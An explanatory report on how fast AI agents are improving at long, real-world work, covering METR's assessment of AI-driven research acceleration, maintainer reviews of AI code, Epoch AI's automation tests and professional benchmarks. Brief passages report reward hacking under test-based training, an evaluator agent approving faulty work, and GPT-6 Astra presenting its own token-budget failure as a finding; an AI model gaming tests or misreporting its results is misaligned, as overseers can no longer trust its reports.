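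METR's main measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because earlier scores understated Anthropic's models, which would make the later rise look too steep. The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

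METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the effects of the different causes add up, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase that made progress 1.9 times as fast as before, and progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast. But the estimate doesn't come from a controlled experiment, and METR thinks other factors probably influenced the initial acceleration in late 2025.

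Readers can't check a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the matter.

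According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks. That analysis might have shown which parts of the research still depend on people.

The redactions also obscured how close Anthropic was to a threshold in its own safety policy, which the company reaches when AI plausibly doubles the overall pace of progress. In August the company publicly said the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's public findings as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, though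 she didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. METR's reviewers, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), consider it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

If research progress became twice as fast, that would be strong evidence that agents are useful to researchers, but much weaker evidence that they can work alone for weeks. Researchers with many agents, each handling a few hours' work and asking for help when stuck, might speed up research by the same amount.

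### Google's code changes

In October, Google DeepMind released its own figures alongside its model Gemini 4 Argon. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress.

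The 88% includes any change that an agent completed after a person gave it direction, and some that it might have completed anyway, so it is not a failure rate. The remaining 12% is closer to OpenAI's measure of finishing without intervention, but it covers code changes of every size, and a developer may steer an agent through a five-minute change out of habit. Google's figure does show that writing most of the code is very different from working without help.

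### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

These internal results are well below METR's benchmark horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that the gap is 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google, measured at an 80% success rate.

Each ratio is a benchmark horizon divided by a company horizon. METR has no reliable horizons for many recent models, so Naam estimates them from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ratios of 33 and 41 are "model-matched", meaning they compare the companies' results with estimates for corresponding models. Another of Naam's charts uses the best model available on 1 September and gives a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The choice of model therefore changes the gap about fourfold, and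 the matched comparison is fairer.

Faisal's summary of the analysis gives OpenAI an internal horizon of 16 minutes, after an adjustment, and Google nine. OpenAI's figure is easy to check roughly. With the slope of 0.46 calculated above, October's two success rates imply a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours. The 80% horizon is then:

2.2 hours / 2^(1.386 / 0.46) ≈ 16 minutes

This matches Naam's figure, but the calculation leaves out the adjustment, so the match may be partly luck. Google's nine-minute figure is harder to reproduce. Calculating a time horizon requires success rates at different task lengths, and the 88% is a single share for all code changes, so it isn't enough without further data or assumptions.

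The benchmark horizons are also not quite consistent with the reported ratios. If the internal horizons are 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, ratios of 33 and 41 imply benchmark horizons of about 8.8 and 6.2 hours. Faisal gives roughly 11 and 5 hours, which fit only if the two ratios are swapped. Either way, the benchmark horizon is more than 30 times the internal one for both companies.

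Sixteen minutes is also far below the two-to-four-hour band, so the result depends on the shape of the curve between them. A Weibull curve through the same two points gives about 10 minutes. The middle of the curve is less sensitive, and it tells a different story about growth. Applying the logistic calculation to March's success rates as well gives:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
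|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. The bottom row is consistent with this argument. But the 50% horizon, which lies much closer to the measured bands, doubled in about five months, not much longer than the 4.3 months METR measured in January. Neither doubling time is precise, because there are only two success rates per month and the mix of tasks changes. The slow growth at 80% might be real, since agents could be getting better at hard requests without becoming more reliable on easy ones. It might also come from extending a fitted curve too far.

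### Replies to Naam

One objection is that some real requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. METR checks its tasks and discards broken ones, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that doesn't exist or to make an experiment work when the idea behind it is wrong. If the classifier marks these as failures, they lower the success rate for tasks of every length.

A few such requests can have a large effect on the estimated horizon. If one in five requests in each band were impossible, the success rates on the rest would be 57.5% and 43.75%, instead of 46% and 35%. The same calculation would then give an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about 12-fold. If one in ten were impossible, the horizon would be 26 minutes. OpenAI's exclusion of uncertain outcomes may already remove some of these requests. And an agent that does the wrong thing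 in response to a vague request has still failed the person who made it, because a good employee would have asked what they meant.

Another reply is that people delegate harder work as models improve. A researcher who gave agents tidy three-hour tasks in March might give them messy three-hour tasks in October, which would hide part of the improvement even among tasks of similar length. Some evidence suggests that requests are becoming more ambitious. OpenAI's September report found that delegation of higher-level and longer tasks was becoming more common. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found the same outside the company. The share of individual Codex users who made at least one request estimated to require more than eight hours of work from an experienced person rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

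This reply is mainly about growth and can't explain why agents fail so many of the tasks they get today. The shift could also have the opposite effect if researchers learn what agents do well and stop giving them other tasks. Separating the two effects would require giving each new model the same set of real requests.

The ECI is also an imperfect way to link the two kinds of data, since a model can do well on its benchmarks without doing equally well on METR's long software tasks. Because horizons grow exponentially, a modest error in the score can double or halve the estimated horizon, which would turn 33 into 66 or 17. METR's own measurements are unreliable above 16 hours, so there is little reliable data to check the conversion against for the strongest models. Removing the gap would take an error of about five doublings in the same direction, which seems unlikely.

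Naam also considers the objection that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies. Readers can't check this from Anthropic's 26% figure because the company hasn't published success rates by task length. Naam criticises Anthropic for releasing less detailed data than OpenAI, which seems fair given that most of METR's best evidence is redacted.

Another difference is that nobody interrupts METR's agents, so an agent can make a mistake, notice it an hour later and still pass. A researcher at an AI company who sees the same mistake will probably step in at once, and the run then no longer counts as finished without intervention. Some of the apparent failures in the companies' data may therefore be runs where researchers stepped in because they were impatient or wanted to save time.

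At 50% success, the gap is smaller. If GPT-6 Astra has a benchmark horizon of 40 hours at that rate, it is about 18 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's October data, which matches the largest difference METR found between contractors and maintainers. Familiarity with the project could explain the whole gap, but only if OpenAI's classifier estimates how long an expert insider would take and METR's largest difference is typical. Untidy requests therefore probably account for some of the gap.

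Naam's title therefore goes too far. METR measures performance on self-contained tasks that a program can grade, and those measurements can be right even if agents do poorly on other kinds of tasks. But the poor results do show that an 80% benchmark horizon of nine hours doesn't mean an agent can be left alone with most day-long jobs. In October, agents at OpenAI finished about a third of such jobs without help, even though staff there know the tools well and have early access to the best models.

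## Work that no automatic test can grade

An automatic test can check that a rebuilt calendar program prints the right characters, but a person has to judge whether a report is clear or an experiment was worth running. Projects that take weeks usually include a lot of work that needs this kind of judgment. Even in software, where automatic tests are most common, a test only runs the code on certain inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so code can pass every test and still be so tangled that the next programmer has to rewrite it.

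### Working code that isn't ready to use

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. It couldn't see the 26 tests the original developer had written for the function. Those tests check what the function returns, so a correct function would pass them even if the agent wrote no documentation and no tests of its own.

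The agent passed all of the original developers' tests in 38% of its runs, with a 95% interval of 19 to 57%. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions, chosen at random with at most one per task, and checked them for five kinds of fault. All 15 had at least one of these faults, so the project could not have accepted any of them without substantial extra work.

| Fault | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
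|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

One of the four submissions that passed had a fault in its core function that the tests missed. The other faults were nearly as common in submissions that passed as in those that failed, so the test results were little help in predicting them.

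If an agent met each of five standards 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). To produce acceptable work 80% of the time, it would have to meet each standard about 96% of the time.

Four submissions are too few to show how often working code is acceptable. If half of all working code were acceptable, four out of four would still be rejected one time in 16. The two projects also have hundreds of contributors and very high standards, and METR used a basic harness. Some of the faults would have been easy to fix, for example by reminding the agent to add documentation.

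### What maintainers accept

METR's next study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), covered far more submissions. Four maintainers of three open-source projects, who decide what those projects accept, reviewed 296 AI-written code changes. The changes addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that Anthropic and OpenAI regularly cite to show their models' progress (The Decoder, *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*). Five models wrote the changes, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025.

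The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, much as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them which ones an AI had written. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions and gave their main reason. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. A change that failed the automatic tests counted as rejected.

Maintainers are inconsistent reviewers, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, half the rate for the human-written ones, the model scores 50%.

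Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Models scored 24 percentage points lower when the maintainers graded their changes than when the automatic grader did, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the reported problem, or fixed it and broke something else. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than Anthropic's models. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. Fussiness about final details can't explain the whole gap between maintainers' judgments and the automatic scores, because when METR counted any change that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the scores were still only about half the automatic ones.

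Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write the tests in a code change to check that specific change, so the tests may reject an equally good alternative. For example, a test might require an error message to have a particular wording. This seems to be rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 issues and found a valid change for only one of them.

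METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons. Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes according to the tests and about 8 minutes according to the maintainers. If the same ratio held for a model with a 40-hour horizon on tests, maintainers would accept half of its work only on tasks of about six hours. Nobody knows whether the ratio would hold for such a model. SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, which makes these horizons unstable, and the human-written changes in the sample averaged only about 17 lines of code.

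The agents had one attempt, whereas human developers usually get feedback and try again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. Newer models might also do better.

### What training rewards

If developers train future models mainly on automatic scores, the gap between work that passes tests and work that is acceptable could grow. Reinforcement learning makes the behaviour that scores best more likely. If the scores come only from tests, a clear 40-line solution and a tangled 200-line one earn the same reward if both pass, and training will favour tangled solutions if they pass slightly more often. Cheating that fools the tests also earns the full reward. METR warns that optimising models for such scores could increase cheating without making people correspondingly more productive.

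The gap between how often a model passes the tests and how often people accept its work can widen even if quality doesn't get worse. Suppose a model passes the tests on 40% of tasks and people accept half of the work that passes, or 20% of the total. If a later model passes on 80% and people still accept half, the accepted share rises to 40% and the gap grows from 20 points to 40. If training also made the code worse, so that people accepted only 30% of what passed, the accepted share would be 24%, a gain of only 4 points while the pass rate rose by 40.

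In METR's data, the maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, which is consistent with quality staying the same. But this result is shaky, because the difference fell to 4 points a year and was no longer statistically significant when METR kept only models that were the best available at their release.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can easily check the answers. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, perhaps because recent training hasn't focused on working without external tools, but there was little early WeirdML data for comparison. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check.

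There are also reasons to expect the gap to close. METR saw its agent make partial progress on tasks such as documentation, and thinks agents could be improving at such work about as fast as at core programming, while remaining worse at it. Developers could also have a language model judge the whole result and use its verdict as the reward, but this requires a good judge. Anthropic's evaluator agent at first found real faults in web applications but approved the applications anyway, so its verdicts would have rewarded bad work.

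### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

METR has tested whether models have this kind of judgement. In the November 2026 assessment that introduced TH2, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that are hard to grade automatically but matter for AI research. In one, models scored philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people. METR had already used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, perhaps the same one, in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). Philosophical arguments are a useful test because there is often no agreed answer to look up, and a well-written argument can still be bad.

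In another task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the evaluations. A program can check that an evaluation runs, but it is much harder to tell whether it measures something important, whether it is the right difficulty for current models, and whether a researcher could learn anything from the results.

It isn't clear how well the models did. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also says that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both statements could be true if the bar is a competent design, even one that METR's staff had no use for. The staff's verdict might also apply only to some of the models. The ratings suggest that models have improved, but work rated "borderline" is still far from what a researcher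 could rely on.

Similar weaknesses appeared in a longer piece of research. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that last several weeks.

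In an evaluation published in November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR based this mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic, which could also edit the published summary before METR approved it. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

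According to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. One obstacle is the number of reviews required. Suppose experts accept 30% of one model's designs and 40% of its successor's. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 350 independent reviews per model. At an hour each, the reviews would take more than two months of full-time work for each model, and the reviewers' standards could change in the meantime.

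### The Epoch Automation Reports

Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work, using the standards it applies to people. Senior researcher Anson Ho gave AI some of the tasks in his job, and it failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the larger project that followed, the Epoch Automation Reports.

Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Epoch AI gave each model about as much background as a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. The models had one attempt per task and no human help.

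Epoch AI graded the results with a rubric listing the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. The score is the share of those requirements that the model's work met, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%. Hong and colleagues say that any of this work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

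The best models were strongest at coding and data analysis. They had more trouble with tasks that involved judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. When asked to design a graphic, Fable 5.1 crammed far too much information into one chart, even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's style. An Epoch AI designer given the same task produced a simple chart.

### A pilot experiment that went wrong

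One task involved running a pilot experiment, a small trial that researchers use to find problems before a full study. GPT-6 Astra had to test other models, but it set their token budget so low that in 22% of the runs the model being tested couldn't return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

If 22 of 100 runs produced no answer and 55 of the other 78 were correct, accuracy would be 55% with the empty runs counted as wrong and 71% with them left out. With a larger token budget, accuracy on the same runs could be anywhere from 55%, if all 22 new answers were wrong, to 77%, if all were right. The experiment can't narrow this range. It could also rank the models in the wrong order, because models that reason longer would run out of tokens more often.

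A careful researcher would notice that the empty runs had all stopped at the token limit, and would repeat a few with more tokens. METR's staff routinely check for this problem when they measure time horizons. An automatic test could easily miss it, because the code ran and the share of empty answers may well have been calculated correctly, but Astra misinterpreted that number. If nobody caught the mistake, the full study could use the same token budget and repeat the error at much greater expense.

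### Why 65% of a rubric isn't 65% of the work

A rubric score counts the requirements a model meets, but some take much longer than others. Hong and colleagues note that models can suggest promising research directions but struggle with the harder job of turning them into experiments that someone could run. A model might therefore get most of its points from the easier requirements.

Suppose a task takes an employee ten hours and has 20 requirements. An agent meets 13 of them, or 65%, but those 13 account for only four of the ten hours. The employee spends an hour and a half checking everything, since nobody knows in advance which requirements the agent missed, and then six hours doing the failed parts. Delegating the task saves two and a half hours, or 25%. If one of the failures is a token budget that ruined the experiment, the employee also has to rerun it and rewrite the conclusions,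 which could easily use up the remaining saving.

Unacceptable work can still be useful. METR estimated that the 15 submissions in its 2025 study would take an average of 42 minutes each to repair, and that those that passed the tests would take 26 minutes. The original developers took an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks themselves, so repairing a submission that passed would take about a third as long as doing a typical task from scratch. The repair times are rough guesses by people who didn't maintain the projects, and they don't seem to include the time needed to find the faults.

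The 65% is also hard to interpret without a human score to compare it with. Employees' first drafts might not meet every requirement either, just as maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human-written changes in METR's study. The models also had no chance to revise their work after comments, as an employee can.

### Tasks that models can already do

Epoch AI dropped one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. This step used to need a person's corrections, but the organisation now partly automates it in its daily work.

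Dropping the task also makes the models look slightly worse. If every task counts equally, adding a twelfth with a score of 100% would raise the average from 65% to about 68%. More importantly, a test that drops tasks once models can do them will always consist of tasks they can't do, so the October result doesn't show what share of Epoch AI's work still needs people.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on those two models and four others. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest ECI scores. They may still have improved since October. A model that went from 65% to 90% on every task would leave much less for a person to correct but would still fail every task.

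## Results in professions outside software

Epoch AI's office tasks all come from one organisation, but several larger tests cover professions from law to animation. The same model's score can vary widely between these tests. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 73.5% on APEX-Agents and 12% on GDPx.

### The main tests

GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of more than 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and OpenAI says each one comes from a real work product, such as a legal brief or an engineering blueprint. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *Agents' Last Exam* that the tasks take people hours to days. The model gets a request with any supporting files and produces a document, spreadsheet or presentation. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field then ranks the model's work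 against a professional's without knowing which is which.

When GDPval launched, experts rated the best models' work as at least equal to the professional's on about half of the 220 public tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*. It is less clear how today's models compare with professionals. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October article by EconoTimes (2026). Mercor, a company that builds tests of professional work, lists a top score of 79.9% on the public tasks in its *GDPval* leaderboard, but it may not calculate scores as OpenAI did.

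Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* rates models with the Elo system from chess. Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points, against 1,600 for the reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With the usual Elo formula, Opus 5.5's work would beat the reference model's this often:

1 / (1 + 10^(−266/400)) ≈ 82%

The rating doesn't show how often it would beat a professional's.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a test built from whole freelance projects. The test's creators collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on the hiring site Upwork and kept 240, in 23 fields that include architecture, video and data analysis. The AI agent gets the client's brief and the input files. Three people then compare its work with what the freelancer delivered and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours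 and cost $200. The mean was 28.9 hours, because a few projects took far longer.

The often-quoted RLI score of 2.5% (six of the 240 projects) is from 2025. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, reports Anthropic's November figures of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 (equivalent to 99 projects), 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

Part of the increase came from giving the agents more resources. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. In July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, most models had $50 and Fable 5 had $150. The July agents could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Still, Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8 in the July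 round, which suggests that the models also improved a lot.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips, released GDPx in November 2026. It worked with 14 specialised data companies to write 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, biology, materials science and chip design. It chose fields where a stronger model would be most valuable, including several that mostly involve computing, such as cybersecurity and software engineering. Opus 5.5 led at launch with 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had scored 16.4%.

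Agents' Last Exam, led by researchers at Berkeley, covers 55 fields. More than 250 experts submitted projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. The agent gets up to five hours on a virtual computer with the input files and the software an expert would use. A program then checks the result, usually against a reference that the agent can't see.

In June, the best agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, passed 24% of the public tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports scores on a newer set of 122 tasks as of late November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 45.9%, followed by Opus 5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 3.1 Pro with 43.4% each. The two task sets differ, so the increase doesn't measure progress exactly.

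### Why the same model gets such different scores

The table gives Opus 5.5's results on four tests. Its score on APEX-Agents, a set of multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, comes from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*.

| Test | Opus 5.5 | Work |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 73.5% | Multi-hour office tasks with documents and spreadsheets |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 43.4% | Expert projects, often in specialist software |
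| Remote Labor Index | 21.3% | Whole freelance projects, many of them visual |
| GDPx | 12% | Very hard tasks in 11 high-value fields |

Part of the variation comes from what the graders compare the work with. If GDPval graders never declared a tie, a model as good as the professional should score about 50%, because each would win half the time. On the RLI, a second competent freelancer would probably score well above 50%, because a client might accept either person's work. A model can also win a GDPval comparison with work that nobody should use, if the professional's version is worse.

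Strict grading lowers scores further. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam but scored 77.4% when partly correct work received partial credit. In the Epoch Automation Reports, too, work could score high on a rubric without being good enough to use. In many Agents' Last Exam tasks, a serious fault makes the whole score zero. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if the tool would hit something, even if the finished shape would be accurate.

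In GDPx, the law and finance tasks are graded all-or-nothing by default. Safety filters also block some work on cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment (research on making AI systems behave as intended). If the filters blocked everything in those three fields, and all 11 fields counted equally, GPT-6.2 Astra's overall 19.3% would correspond to an average of 26.5% in the other eight (19.3 × 11/8). The filters probably block much less, and even this upper limit on their effect wouldn't explain most of the gap between GDPx and the other tests.

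A whole project also gives an agent more chances to fail than a single document does. In one RLI project, the client supplied a scanned plan, photographs and measurements of a home, and wanted an accurate floor plan, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. All of these have to be good and show the same rooms. Among the failed projects in the first round of testing, 36% were missing something and 15% had inconsistencies, such as a house that changed shape between views.

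Many RLI projects require the agent to judge how something looks or sounds. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. Fable 5 produced a much better engagement ring than earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone looked crude. According to the Center for AI Safety, a client wouldn't have accepted Fable 5's bathroom, ring or animated advertisement as finished work.

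Text isn't always easier than other media, though. The few successes in the first round included making sound effects and logos, and separating a singer's voice from the music. The agents had image and speech generators, which could do much of this work directly. Agents did worse when they had to operate specialist software and judge the result. In Agents' Last Exam, 34% of the public tasks call mainly for software with a graphical interface, but agents often wrote a script instead.

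Automated judges can miss these faults. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would, and adjusted it to match people's verdicts on earlier models. On newer models it was far too generous:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models nearly correctly. It could therefore help a developer choose between two models, but not help a client estimate how much of the work would be usable.

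### Time horizons in other fields

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) compared METR's software results with benchmarks in mathematics, science, computer use, video, robotics and self-driving. The leading models had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics contests and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to use a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Horizons doubled every few months in most of these fields, but self-driving improved much more slowly.

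If two fields improve equally fast, the weaker one stays the same number of months behind. A 40-fold gap is 5.3 doublings and a 100-fold gap is 6.6, so at four months per doubling, computer use would trail software by about 21 to 27 months. If the same ratios still held, a model with a 40-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 24 to 60 minutes when using a graphical interface.

METR's comparison provides little evidence about most professions. Contest problems and science questions have short, definite answers, and none of the benchmarks covered the work of a lawyer or an architect.

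The RLI allows a more direct check, because the freelancers reported how long each project took. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by length and found that agents' success rates were flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, so a time horizon would have been meaningless. Transcribing music is still too hard for current models, although a skilled person can do it quickly. Models can also finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

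Length could still matter despite this result. Suppose an agent succeeds at 10% of five-hour music jobs and 5% of ten-hour ones, and at 40% of 20-hour illustration jobs and 30% of 40-hour ones. Longer jobs are harder in both fields, but combining the two would make longer jobs look easier. There were also few successes to analyse, since Fable 5 completed 38 of the 240 projects. If the projects were split into four equal groups by length, each group's success rate would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, enough to hide a moderate decline.

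Other evidence supports METR's finding that AI performance in different fields improves together. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of AI performance on more than 6,000 text tasks, drawn from a US government list of what each occupation does. They found that AI mostly improved gradually across many tasks, with little evidence of sudden jumps in a few. They included only text tasks that a language model could plausibly help with, so the finding doesn't extend to video or design.

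### Law, finance, engineering, design and science

The next table shows the best scores in separate tests of several fields. Snorkel AI lists all of them except APEX-Agents.

| Field | Test | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, law and consulting | APEX-Agents | 75.5% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 68.1% | GPT-6 Astra |
| Law | SnorkelLegal | 46.0% | Gemini 4 Argon |
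| Insurance | SnorkelUnderwrite 2.0 | 30.5% | Grok 4.7 |
| Manufacturing | SnorkelManufacturing | 27.8% | Muse Wonder |
| Finance | SnorkelFinance 2.0 | 25.1% | Grok 4.6 |
| Financial modelling | MBABench 2.0 | 15.8% | GPT-6 Astra |

Scores on the tests that involve finance range from 15.8% to 75.5%, which is as wide as the range of the whole table, so the table does not rank professions. In MBABench, agents build financial models in spreadsheets, while in SnorkelFinance they have to gather evidence and follow compliance rules.

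Comparing fields within a single test avoids some of this problem. Sun and colleagues averaged the scores of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 by field in Agents' Last Exam, with partial credit. Both models scored about 55 to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, 50 to 55% in business and law, and under 25% in education. Some of these averages may depend on very few tasks. The newer public set has 19 tasks in business and finance, but only two in law and two in education and information.

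Programs can check many results in engineering and science. In Agents' Last Exam, one biology task requires the agent to find genetic variants in a genome, and the grader compares its list with the known answer. An engineering task requires the agent to lay out a working circuit board. A law task involves calculating fees from a billing register, which is easy to check but only a small part of legal work. It is harder to check whether a contract protects a client, and a mistake might go unnoticed for years.

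Scores varied more than threefold between fields, even though Sun and colleagues accepted only tasks with checkable results. The high science score in the table fits the idea that fields are easier to automate when their results are easy to check, but ease of checking probably doesn't explain all the variation. They think agents do best in fields close to programming because developers train them on more of that work. Roughly three quarters of the failures they classified for Claude Opus 4.7 came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which they attribute mainly to a lack of specialist knowledge.

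AI performance in design is harder to judge because published RLI scores combine all fields. Design work has few automatic checks, which is why the RLI uses human graders. But a client can often see at a glance that a logo is wrong, whereas checking a financial model may take hours. Delegating design work may therefore be worthwhile even at a fairly low success rate, provided that the faults are visible.

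### How many of the tasks take weeks

Most of these tasks would take a person less than a week. APEX-Agents tasks take hours, and GDPval tasks take hours to days. Kan and colleagues selected GDPx's fields for their value, so low scores show that the tasks are hard but not that they take a person a long time.

The number of week-long projects in the RLI can be estimated from the median and the mean. The Center for AI Safety reports that human times follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. The spread σ of that curve is:

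σ = √(2 ln(mean / median)) = √(2 ln(28.9 / 11.5)) ≈ 1.36

The share of projects longer than 40 hours is then:

1 − Φ(ln(40 / 11.5) / 1.36) ≈ 18%

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. About 43 of the 240 projects would therefore have taken more than a working week, and about six would have taken more than a working month (167 hours).

If Fable 5.2 did as well on the 43 long projects as on the rest, it completed about 18 of them. That would be good evidence that agents can do some week-long work outside software without help. But the finding that length made no difference comes from earlier models, and with only 43 projects, the success rate would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Some of the projects may also take people a long time because of repetitive manual work, such as drawing an animation frame by frame, which software can do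 much faster.

Agents' Last Exam probably contains more week-long work, since experts submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks. But to make each project gradable, they had to specify the input files, software and expected result. Someone given all that might finish much sooner than the expert who had to work it out. In June, most agents passed none of the 38 hardest tasks, and the best passed one.

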